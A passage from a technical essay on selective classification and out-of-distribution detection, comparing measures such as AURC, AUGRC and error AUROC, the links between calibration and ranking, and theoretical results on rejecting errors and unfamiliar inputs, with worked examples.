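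Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, looks for the lowest threshold whose bound is below the target. It sorts the labelled inputs by confidence and starts in the middle of the list. If the bound there is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. With 5,000 inputs this takes 13 steps. The bound at each step can fail by chance, so the algorithm allows each one a failure probability of $\delta/13$, which keeps the chance that any of the 13 fails below $\delta$.

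They tried it with $\delta = 0.001$ on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, where they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five, coverage was about 59% with a target of 2%. The error rate on new images stayed below the reported bound in every experiment.

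The reported bounds are nevertheless tighter than the formula allows. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted 3,911 of 5,000 images, of which 31 were misclassified. The paper gives a bound of 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.3% with $\delta = 0.001$, and about 1.5% after dividing $\delta$ by 13. The other rows show similar discrepancies. They don't affect the proof, but a 99.9% guarantee would need stricter thresholds, so the published coverages are somewhat too high.

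The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the labelled ones. If the cat, dog and horse classifier starts receiving photographs of cars, its error rate can rise far above the bound.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible threshold. The table gives this curve for the ten predictions, with one more accepted in each row.

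| Coverage | Threshold | Answer added | Selective risk | Lowest possible selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.95 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.90 | wrong | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.85 | right | 0.200 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.80 | right | 0.167 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | wrong | 0.286 | 0 | 0.2 |
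| 80% | 0.65 | right | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.55 | right | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.50 | wrong | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | | | **0.167** | **0.065** | **0.12** |

The curve rises at each wrong answer and then falls with each right one. It ends at the overall error rate whatever the ranking, because at full coverage the classifier answers every input.

The fifth column shows what a perfect ranking of the same ten answers would achieve, with the three errors ranked last. Even with this ranking, the classifier must accept an error once coverage exceeds 70%, because only seven of its answers are right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the limit for any overall accuracy $a$ and coverage $c$. The best possible accuracy among accepted answers is 1 if $c \le a$, and $a/c$ otherwise.

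### AURC and excess AURC

A classifier whose curve is below another's at every coverage is the better choice for abstention. Curves often cross, though, so ranking many classifiers requires a single number. The most common is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. For a finite test set, it is the average of the selective risks, which is 0.167 here. Ordering the answers at random would give 0.3 on average, the same as the error rate.

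AURC depends heavily on accuracy as well as on ranking. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL has the higher accuracy and the better AURC, but no confidence threshold gets its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half, so it is the right choice for someone who needs 95% accuracy, despite its worse AURC.

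Excess AURC is an attempt to remove the effect of accuracy. It subtracts the best AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy, which leaves the area between the two curves. For the ten predictions this is 0.167 − 0.065, or 0.103 before rounding. With a large test set and an error rate $r$, the best possible AURC is

$$\int_{1-r}^{1} \left(1 - \frac{1-r}{c}\right) dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For $r = 0.3$ this gives 0.050 rather than 0.065, because a curve with ten points only roughly approximates the smooth one.

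Subtracting the best possible AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Galil and colleagues consider two classifiers that each give every input the same confidence. Neither can rank inputs at all, so a pure measure of ranking would score them equally. One is 20% accurate and the other 80%, and their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2. The best possible AURCs at those accuracies are 0.482 and 0.022, which leaves excess AURCs of 0.318 and 0.178. (The integral gives 0.322 for the first; 0.318 corresponds to averaging over 100 coverage levels.)

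Excess AURC also doesn't always favor the more accurate classifier. For a constant confidence, it equals $-a \ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. This is largest at an accuracy of about 37% and falls on both sides, so a classifier that was right 5% of the time would score 0.150, better than the one that was right 80% of the time. Few classifiers worth deploying are that inaccurate, but the example shows that excess AURC doesn't measure ranking quality alone.

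### Error AUROC and the dispute over it

Error AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the fraction of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The ten predictions contain 7 × 3 = 21 right-wrong pairs. Three right answers rank above the first error, five above the second and seven above the third, so the error AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714. Changing the confidences without changing their order does not affect it, and giving every answer the same confidence yields 0.5 at any accuracy.

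Psychologists use the Goodman-Kruskal gamma correlation, which equals twice the AUROC minus one, to test how well people judge their own answers. Galil and colleagues convert published results on people to AUROCs and find values mostly between 0.6 and 0.75, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for their ImageNet classifiers, though they concede that comparing across different tasks is somewhat unfair.

Because error AUROC leaves out accuracy, it can improve while a classifier gets worse. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, demonstrated this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the right answers with the lowest confidence and changed them to wrong ones, leaving every confidence as it was. The altered classifier is never more accurate than the original, whatever the threshold. The measures moved as follows:

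| Answers made wrong, out of 10,000 | Accuracy (%) | Error AUROC (%) | AURC (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1 | 94.2 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3 | 98.1 | 0.605 |

The same thing happens with the ten predictions. If the ninth answer were wrong too, error AUROC would rise from 0.714 to 0.833, because the new error is ranked near the bottom, where errors should be. AURC, where higher is worse, would rise from 0.167 to 0.189, correctly reflecting a worse classifier. Ding and colleagues conclude that error AUROC is fair only for comparing scores on the same classifier, and recommend AURC for all other comparisons.

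Galil and colleagues reject this for three reasons:

- The experiment is artificial. A real network that changed its prediction would almost certainly change its confidence too, and the logits would have to shift in a very particular way for it not to.
- If someone kept making low-confidence answers wrong until error AUROC reached 1, the result would be a classifier whose confidence separated right from wrong perfectly. They regard this as a real improvement for users who want answers without risk.
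- Error AUROC doesn't favour inaccurate classifiers in practice. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest error AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

The second argument is the weakest. Ranking the ten predictions perfectly this way would mean making every answer after the fourth wrong, which leaves only the top three right. The original classifier gives only those three answers at a threshold of 0.95, and it can answer more photographs at lower thresholds, so the alteration gains the user nothing. The survey result is better evidence, but it shows only that error AUROC and accuracy were nearly unrelated among those classifiers. It doesn't show that, when two classifiers differ in accuracy, the one with the higher error AUROC is the better choice.

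The two measures mostly agree when two classifiers are equally accurate. Ding and colleagues prove that one of these classifiers has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it also has the better risk-coverage curve throughout, so the measures can disagree only when the curves cross.

### AUGRC

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC averages the wrong quantity. AURC averages selective risk, which is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. That chance matters to a patient with an accepted diagnosis, but the paper argues that an assessment of the whole system should use the generalized risk, which is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and misclassified. The last column of the table above lists the generalized risk. The area under its curve, called AUGRC, is 0.12 for the ten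 predictions.

Chow's costs give another reason to use generalized risk. At any threshold, the average cost per input is the generalized risk plus $d$ times the share of inputs withheld. At a threshold of 0.80 this is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2, which matches the total of 2 for ten photographs. If two classifiers have the same coverage, the difference in their average costs is exactly the difference in their generalized risks. Selective risk must be multiplied by coverage before it can be used this way.

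The two averages treat confident errors very differently. With ten predictions, a single error adds these amounts:

| Place of the error in the list | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 4th | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.01 |

When predictions are ranked from most to least confident, an error's weight decreases linearly with rank in AUGRC, while AURC concentrates the weight on errors near the top, and more so in larger test sets. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in the most confident prediction counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

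As a result, AURC can get worse when the ranking gets better. Suppose the three errors were in third, ninth and tenth place instead of fourth, seventh and tenth. Accuracy would be the same and error AUROC would improve from 0.714 to 0.762, but AURC would worsen from 0.167 to 0.174. AUGRC would improve from 0.12 to 0.11. Traub and colleagues prove that AUGRC always improves when accuracy or error AUROC improves and the other stays fixed, because it depends on nothing else:

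$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here AUROC is the error AUROC and $a$ is the accuracy. For two predictions drawn at random, the chance that both are wrong is $(1-a)^2$. The chance that one is right and the other is wrong but has higher confidence is $2a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})$. AUGRC is half the sum of these chances. It equals $(1-a)^2/2$ for a perfect ranking and $(1-a)/2$ for a random one. For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.105 instead of 0.12. The gap is the error rate divided by twice the number of predictions, so it is negligible in a test set of ordinary size.

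To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues used each one to rank 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. The top three scores changed between measures on five of the six datasets. They resampled each test set 500 times, and the rankings were stable enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison can't show which measure is right.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with an extra output for "no answer" had higher accuracy and error AUROC than a network that averaged its confidence over random dropout masks, but its AURC was worse because of a few very confident errors among 446. When Traub and colleagues looked at the confident errors of both networks, they found ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. AURC can therefore depend heavily on a few labelling mistakes in the test set.

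Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train language models with a reward based on AURC. They consider its extra weight on confident answers sensible because those answers are kept at almost any threshold. This view is reasonable for an operator who expects to answer only the easiest inputs and has a test set with clean labels. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still use excess AURC as their main measure and describe it as comparable across networks of different accuracy, which the example of the two constant classifiers contradicts. They also report AUGRC, and error AUROC as a check.

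### Two models for the stock market

The two share-price models from the calibration examples show how much these measures can differ. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.60 when it is right and 0.40 when it is wrong. Galil and colleagues consider B's confidence better because it lets an investor avoid every bad trade.

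| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.18 | A |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | B |
| Error AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 0 | 40% | B |

Galil and colleagues give B's AURC as 0.12, which appears to be a mistake. B ranks perfectly, so its AURC is the lowest possible at its error rate of 0.6, which by the formula above is 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.233. Their conclusion still holds, and A's advantage in AURC is larger than they claim, since B's value is nearly five times A's instead of a little over twice.

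AUGRC, which was not yet available in 2023, also favours A. Whether that is a failure depends on how much a wrong trade loses compared with what a right one earns. If a right trade earns 1 and a wrong one loses $w$, then over 100 predictions an investor who follows all of A's predictions makes $95 - 5w$, and one who follows only B's confident predictions makes 40. A is more profitable unless a wrong trade loses more than 11 times what a right one earns, so it suits most investors, though B is better for someone who can't afford mistakes.

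An investor of the first kind would want to set the error rate directly. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) does this by applying Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to trading.

### Which measure suits which decision

Coverage at a required accuracy, the last row of that table, is the largest share of inputs that a classifier can answer while its answers meet a target accuracy. The ten predictions reach 60% coverage at a target of 80%, and 30% at a target of 90%. Galil and colleagues recommend this measure when the target is known in advance. One of their examples is automatically labelling a huge collection of images, where leaving an image unlabelled does little harm but a wrong label spoils the data.

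The measure uses only one point on the curve, so a few confident errors can change it drastically. If the first of the ten answers were wrong instead of the fourth, coverage at 90% accuracy would fall from 30% to zero. The measure is also too high when the tester chooses the threshold and measures coverage on the same data, the problem Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound addresses.

Sometimes the limit is on coverage instead. A hospital whose doctors can review 40% of scans needs the classifier with the lowest selective risk at 60% coverage, regardless of the rest of the curve. If review capacity varies within a known range, it is enough to average the selective risk over the corresponding range of coverage.

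Other users want to find the errors, for instance so that someone can correct them. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain-tumour classifiers, uses average precision to test whether uncertainty is still useful when errors are rare. To calculate it, one goes through the answers from least to most confident, notes at each error what share of the answers so far were wrong, and averages these shares. For the ten predictions the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/7, which average 0.64. When errors are rare, average precision can be low even if the error AUROC is high, because a reviewer may still have to read many right answers to find each wrong one. However, average precision is very sensitive to accuracy. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, making 20 of 10,000 answers wrong raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same measure, from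 43% to 52%.

When no threshold is fixed and the aim is to choose a whole system, AUGRC is the most defensible single measure, because improving either accuracy or ranking always improves it. A better AUGRC could therefore come from either one. To study the confidence score separately from the classifier's accuracy, researchers need error AUROC, with accuracy reported beside it. If the classifier has to answer every time, as in a weather forecast, these measures of abstention don't apply, and calibration error or the Brier score is more useful.

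## Theory: what one kind of quality implies about another

Calibration and ranking are somewhat related, but neither guarantees the other. Of the two share-price models, model A is calibrated but can't rank its answers, while model B ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated.

### What rescaling can and can't change

Applying a strictly increasing function, such as squaring, to every confidence keeps the predictions in the same order. The ten predictions used earlier have a mean confidence of 0.786 and an accuracy of 0.70, so they are overconfident on average. Squaring their confidences lowers the mean to 0.646, which makes them underconfident on average, but error AUROC is still 0.714 and AURC is still 0.167.

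Detection AUROC and FPR@95 don't change either, as long as the unfamiliar inputs go through the same function. If accuracy always rises with confidence, replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that level is also a strictly increasing change, and it makes calibration perfect. A badly calibrated network can therefore become perfectly calibrated without getting better or worse at detecting cars.

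The function must be strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a step function that never falls but can stay level, so predictions on the same step become tied. Fitted to the ten predictions, it gives the top three a confidence of 1, the next six 2/3 and the last one 0. Error AUROC rises to 0.810 because a tied pair counts as half, though the gain comes partly from fitting and testing on the same data. Rabanser and Papernot treat isotonic regression as preserving the order, which is true only for predictions on different steps.

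Calibration does imply something about ranking once the spread of the confidences is known. Draw two predictions at random, with confidences $S$ and $S'$. If the classifier is calibrated, the first is right and the second wrong with probability $S(1-S')$, and the reverse happens with probability $S'(1-S)$. The difference is $S-S'$, so the more confident prediction is also the likelier one to be right. Averaging over all pairs gives

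$$\text{error AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}|S-S'|}{4a(1-a)}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. A calibrated classifier that reports 0.9 for half of its answers and 0.6 for the other half has an accuracy of 0.75 and an error AUROC of 0.70. One that always reports 0.75 has the same accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.5. So a perfectly calibrated classifier never ranks worse than chance, but how much better it does depends on the spread, which ECE ignores.

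Stricter forms of calibration imply more about ranking. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups of inputs, such as blurred photographs or photographs taken at night. A classifier that gives every input the same confidence fails this test if one group is harder than another. Rabanser and Papernot adapt a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues to show that if the multicalibration error is large, a second model could predict the classifier's mistakes better than its own confidence does, and that if such a model exists, there is some multicalibration error. If the groups are fine enough, confidence must equal each input's true chance of being classified correctly, and no other score computed from the input can rank better. However, the groups contain only familiar inputs.

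### Why temperature scaling can reorder predictions

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number $T$. It looks like a strictly increasing change, and for two classes it is one. With three or more classes it can change the order:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.379 |

To see why, write $d_j$ for the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class $j$. The softmax confidence is then

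$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the classes that were not predicted. With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap means higher confidence at any temperature. With more classes, the balance between the gaps depends on $T$. At a low temperature the closest rival dominates the sum, so the first input, with a rival only 0.1 behind, gets the lower confidence. At a high temperature all the gaps count about equally, and the first input has a total gap of 12.1 against 2 for the second. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.3.

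Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example but conclude that such swaps affect a vanishingly small share of inputs, since the two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, because a pair whose curves cross once stays swapped at every temperature beyond the crossing. Fitting a temperature of 5 therefore reverses every pair whose only crossing lies between 1 and 5. The number of such pairs depends on the network. Measurements on trained networks, including Rabanser and Papernot's, show mostly small effects on ranking.

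### Five sources of the gap to perfect abstention

A strictly increasing recalibration can't improve abstention, so Rabanser and Papernot look at what could. They define a gap at each coverage, which is the accuracy that a perfect ranking would reach among accepted answers minus the accuracy that the classifier actually reaches. They attribute it to five sources:

- Noise: some inputs don't contain enough information to settle the class, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong.
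- Approximation error: the network's answer is worse than the best answer available for that input.
- Ranking error: the classifier accepts the wrong inputs, which costs accuracy compared with accepting those it is most likely to get right.
- Statistical error: a finite test set gives results that vary by chance, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of its size.
- A remainder, mainly from imperfect training and from differences between the training data and the data met in use.

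The theorem bounds the gap by the sum of the first three terms, plus the statistical error when the gap is measured on a finite test set. As printed, the bound fails in a simple case. Suppose the true answer is yes for 10% of inputs, nothing in an input shows which ones, and the classifier always predicts yes. At 10% coverage, a perfect ranking would accept only correct predictions, so the gap is 0.9. But the noise term is 0.1 and the approximation and ranking terms are zero, so the bound is only 0.1. This happens because the approximation term compares the chance that the prediction is correct with the chance that the true answer is yes. These are equal whenever the classifier predicts yes, even if no is far more likely to be correct.

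The idea holds with a small correction, which is to define approximation error as the shortfall from the best possible answer and to average both it and the noise over the inputs that an ideal score would accept. The three terms then add up exactly to the selective risk, which is an upper bound on the gap.

For example, suppose half of the photographs are clear and half are blurred. The best possible classifier would get all the clear ones right and 75% of the blurred ones, while the actual classifier gets 95% and 65%. At 50% coverage, an ideal score would accept only the clear photographs, with no noise and an approximation error of 0.05. A score unrelated to blur would accept half of each kind, so accuracy would be 80% instead of 95%. This adds a ranking error of 0.15 and brings the selective risk to 0.20. Recalibrating the score with a strictly increasing function would not reduce this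 risk, because it would change neither the answers nor their order.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the sources of the gap on "two moons", an artificial dataset in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents in a plane. Accuracy at a given coverage fell as they spread the points until the crescents overlapped. Logistic regression, which can only separate the classes with a straight line, had a larger gap than a small neural network. Shearing, rotating or shifting the test points also widened the gap.

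These results agree with the decomposition, but they don't show how much of the widening comes from ranking alone. Each change also affects accuracy, and the summary measure, excess AURC, depends on both accuracy and ranking. The transformed points also keep their classes, so the tests cover changed conditions but not new classes.

### Abstaining when the confidence is unreliable

Abstention can also improve calibration. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) proposes that a classifier abstain when its confidence is unreliable, whether that confidence is high or low. Its example is a system that estimates from a scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. For a patient with a 30% risk, "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor who knows the risk may treat the patient quite differently. An ordinary selective classifier might answer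 only for patients whose outcome is clear, and those are the patients the doctor needs least help with.

Their requirement, selective calibration, is that the risk estimates are calibrated among the accepted scans:

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s,\; g(X)=1) = s$$

Here $Y=1$ means that the patient develops cancer, $f$ is the predicted risk and $g$ is 1 for accepted scans. Suppose 100 scans all get a predicted risk of 30%. Sixty come from a modern scanner, and 18 of those patients develop cancer. The other forty come from an old scanner, and 24 of those patients do. The overall rate is 42%, so the prediction is too low. If the selector rejects the scans from the old scanner, the prediction matches the 30% rate among the rest. The selector has to use other information about the scan to do this, because a threshold on the predicted risk would accept or reject all 100 together.

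Selective calibration can conflict with low selective risk. If a classifier gives a confidence of 0.6 to a group of answers that are always right, a selector should keep them to improve accuracy but drop them to improve calibration.

Fisch and colleagues prove that at any coverage, some selector leaves calibration error no higher than it would be without selection, but the proof gives no way to find that selector. They train a second network as the selector on artificially altered copies of the training data, hoping it will also work under alterations not used in training. Across several image and lung-cancer tasks, the method reduced calibration error, summarised over coverage levels, by 18 to 25% compared with typical selectors such as a confidence threshold. The alterations don't introduce new classes. If the inputs did include new classes, every accepted input from those classes would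 get a wrong answer whatever the confidence, so keeping the accepted answers calibrated would generally require detecting those inputs too.

### Familiar data puts no limit on scores elsewhere

Suppose the tester adds photographs of two cars to the ten predictions, whose confidences run from 0.50 to 0.99. If the classifier gives both cars a confidence of 0.40, detection AUROC is 1. If it gives both 0.995, detection AUROC is 0. ECE, the Brier score, AURC, AUGRC and error AUROC are the same in both cases, because they depend only on the ten predictions on familiar inputs.

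A larger test set doesn't help, because two functions can agree on every possible photograph of a cat, dog or horse and still disagree on every car. Measures computed from familiar data therefore can't guarantee anything about detection unless we assume something about how the network behaves on other inputs. But networks are not arbitrary functions, and training might rarely produce two that differ in this way.

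One thing is known about how ordinary networks behave far from their training data. Most use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. This makes the network piecewise linear: it divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiply an input by a growing number $\alpha$, and it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit has the form

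$$z_k = \alpha v_k + b_k$$

and the class with the largest slope $v_k$ pulls further and further ahead. If its lead over both rivals is $0.5\alpha$, softmax confidence is 0.45 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.987 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, barring exact ties between classes, confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction. Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument in 2021 to other common measures of uncertainty.

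Temperature scaling only delays this, and with a temperature of 5 the same network still reaches 0.987 at $\alpha = 50$. The maximum logit can behave differently, since it rises without limit if the largest slope is positive but falls without limit if all slopes are negative. Good calibration on familiar data doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on it.

The result has limited bearing on photographs, though, because pixel values have a fixed range. A photograph of a car isn't far away in this sense, so the limit may be irrelevant to it. The theorem is more worrying for measurements without a fixed range, where a faulty sensor could produce a value a thousand times too large.

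### Can detection be learned from familiar data?

In learning theory, a problem is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible result, with as high a probability as desired, using a sample size that does not depend on the population. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) derives a necessary condition for detection to be PAC-learnable and uses it to prove several impossibility theorems. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) similarly proves that rejecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs is not PAC-learnable if the algorithm sees only familiar data and has any choice about when to abstain.

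Suppose, for example, that half of the familiar photographs show daylight scenes and half show night scenes, and that a detector may reject at most half of these familiar photographs. The best detector rejects everything taken at night if the unfamiliar photographs all look like the night scenes, and everything taken by day if they all look like the daylight scenes. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so a training algorithm has to choose the same detector for both. In at least one case, that detector lets through half or more of the unfamiliar photographs, while the best one lets through none.

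Picking the network with the lowest ECE or the highest error AUROC is also an algorithm that uses only familiar data, so it can't guarantee near-optimal detection for every possible population of unfamiliar inputs.

This guarantee is very demanding, since it must cover unfamiliar inputs that look exactly like half of the training set. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also consider non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that doesn't require one sample size to cover every case. Several negative results become positive under this standard, and the paper gives algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable. So the impossibility theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't imply that detection fails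 on typical photographs.

### The best rule for rejecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs

If the populations were known, the best rule would follow from Chow's costs. Let a share $\pi$ of inputs be unfamiliar. Write $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the density of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at $x$, which measures how common such inputs are in each population. Let $r(x)$ be the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong if $x$ is familiar. A wrong answer to a familiar input costs 1, abstaining on a familiar input costs $d$, answering an unfamiliar input costs $u$, and abstaining on an unfamiliar input is free. The expected costs at $x$ are then proportional to

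$$\text{answering: } (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,u, \qquad \text{abstaining: } (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,d$$

Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ shows that the classifier should answer when

$$r(x) + \frac{u\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} < d$$

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) and *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) give versions of this rule. The second paper also replaces the costs with limits on the shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs accepted, or on the precision of acceptance. In both cases, the best score is still the chance of error plus a multiple of the density ratio. If no inputs are unfamiliar, the ratio term disappears and Chow's rule remains. If only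 detection matters, the best score is the density ratio alone.

The table applies the rule to the three photographs from the beginning, with $d = 0.25$, $u = 1$ and 1% of inputs unfamiliar. The chances of error come from the softmax confidences, assuming the network is calibrated, and the density ratios are invented.

| Photograph | Chance of error if familiar | Density ratio | Score | Decision |
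|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.008 | answer |
| Half-hidden animal | 0.404 | 1 | 0.414 | abstain |
| Car | 0.024 | 1,000 | 10.1 | abstain |

The classifier should abstain on the half-hidden animal because of the error term and on the car because of the ratio. With these penalties and 1% of inputs unfamiliar, it should abstain on the car once the ratio exceeds about 22. If 10% were unfamiliar, a ratio of about 2 would be enough.

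Calibration matters for this rule in a way that it doesn't for ranking errors or detection alone, because the rule adds the two terms and so needs the chance of error to be on the right scale. Squaring the confidences, for example, would leave the order of the error terms unchanged but could change the order of the sums.

A score that ignores one of the terms can therefore do worse than the combination. Franc and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data, requiring each method to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. With the density ratio alone, 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs were misclassified, compared with 13.3% with the combination. The chance of error alone could not meet both limits.

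The density ratio is hard to estimate because familiar data contains no information about $p_{\text{out}}$. Franc and colleagues (2024) estimate it from unlabelled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use, which are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Narasimhan and colleagues propose a similar method, and a second one that uses an existing detection score in place of the ratio when no such mixture is available.

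### A perfect classifier can still rank new classes wrongly

Even a perfect network can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For example, a perfect classifier for cats, dogs and horses might be given photographs from a population that also includes cars. The table shows two photographs whose contents are uncertain. The first four columns give the true probabilities, and the last gives the classifier's confidence.

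| Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The classifier learns only from photographs of the three animals, so it reports each animal's probability divided by the total for all three. For the second photograph, this gives 0.16/0.20, or 0.80. On familiar photographs, the classifier has perfect full-distribution calibration, and no score could rank its errors better. Yet it is almost twice as confident about the second photograph, which is probably a car, as it is about the first.

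Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, in some cases, rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence differs from the best rule at every threshold. The maximum logit can also fail, because it too contains no information about the unfamiliar population. These examples are constructed, and an unfamiliar input such as a photograph of an ordinary car may well get low confidence. But the examples show that improving a classifier's quality on familiar data, however far, need not solve detection.

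### Do classifier-based detectors answer the wrong questions?

Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch is fundamental. They object to treating uncertainty about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity. They also object to using distance in feature space, because training only on familiar classes doesn't require a network to learn features that distinguish new ones.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from the nearest class average relative to their usual variation, had a detection AUROC of only 0.537. Switching to a score based on logits doesn't help where features coincide, because the network computes the logits from the features.

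Li and colleagues also estimated how much information the features of ImageNet networks contain by training a linear detector on each network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage real detectors don't have. On the images from new classes that Yang and colleagues had selected, even the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had an error of more than 5%, measured as one minus AUROC. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear detector can only separate the features with a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

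A network's features can also contain useful information that is hard to find. Choosing the feature directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the chosen directions didn't transfer to other sets. For one network, the 32 directions chosen for the new ImageNet classes made it worse at detecting textures and nature photographs.

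A model of the density of familiar inputs supplies only one of the two densities in the ratio. In an example from the same paper, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a perfect model of the familiar density gives them the same score. But the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$, which is 7.4 at 2 and 0.002 at −2. The detection AUROC is 0.86 with the familiar density as the score and 0.92 with the ratio.

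Another proposal is to measure uncertainty about the network itself, for instance by how much several plausible networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrate the effect by fitting only the last, linear layer of a network on increasing amounts of data. The objection is less convincing for whole networks. Two networks that differ only on cars would fit unlimited photographs of cats, dogs and horses equally well, so their disagreement about cars could persist.

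The argument shows that classifier-based detection has no guarantee and must fail in some cases. It doesn't show that detection is usually poor or unrelated to the classifier's quality on familiar data. Li and colleagues accept that existing methods sometimes achieve reasonable results, and that pre-training on more classes generally improves them. A score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still help detect unfamiliar inputs if the two tend to rise together.

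### How a link could arise in practice

A network that ranks its errors well may also detect unfamiliar inputs well, because both depend on the features it has learned. A network that represents fur, hooves and wheels separately may confuse fewer horses with dogs, give lower confidence to the ones it does confuse, and place unfamiliar inputs such as cars away from all the animals. Better features could improve accuracy, error AUROC and detection AUROC together, even though a high score on one does not imply a high score on the others.

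The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks shows where this link would be weak. Its training task required features that separate cats from trucks but none that separate cats from dogs, so its high accuracy did not indicate that it could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The link should be stronger for far inputs than for near ones, and for networks trained on many similar classes than for those trained on a few different ones.

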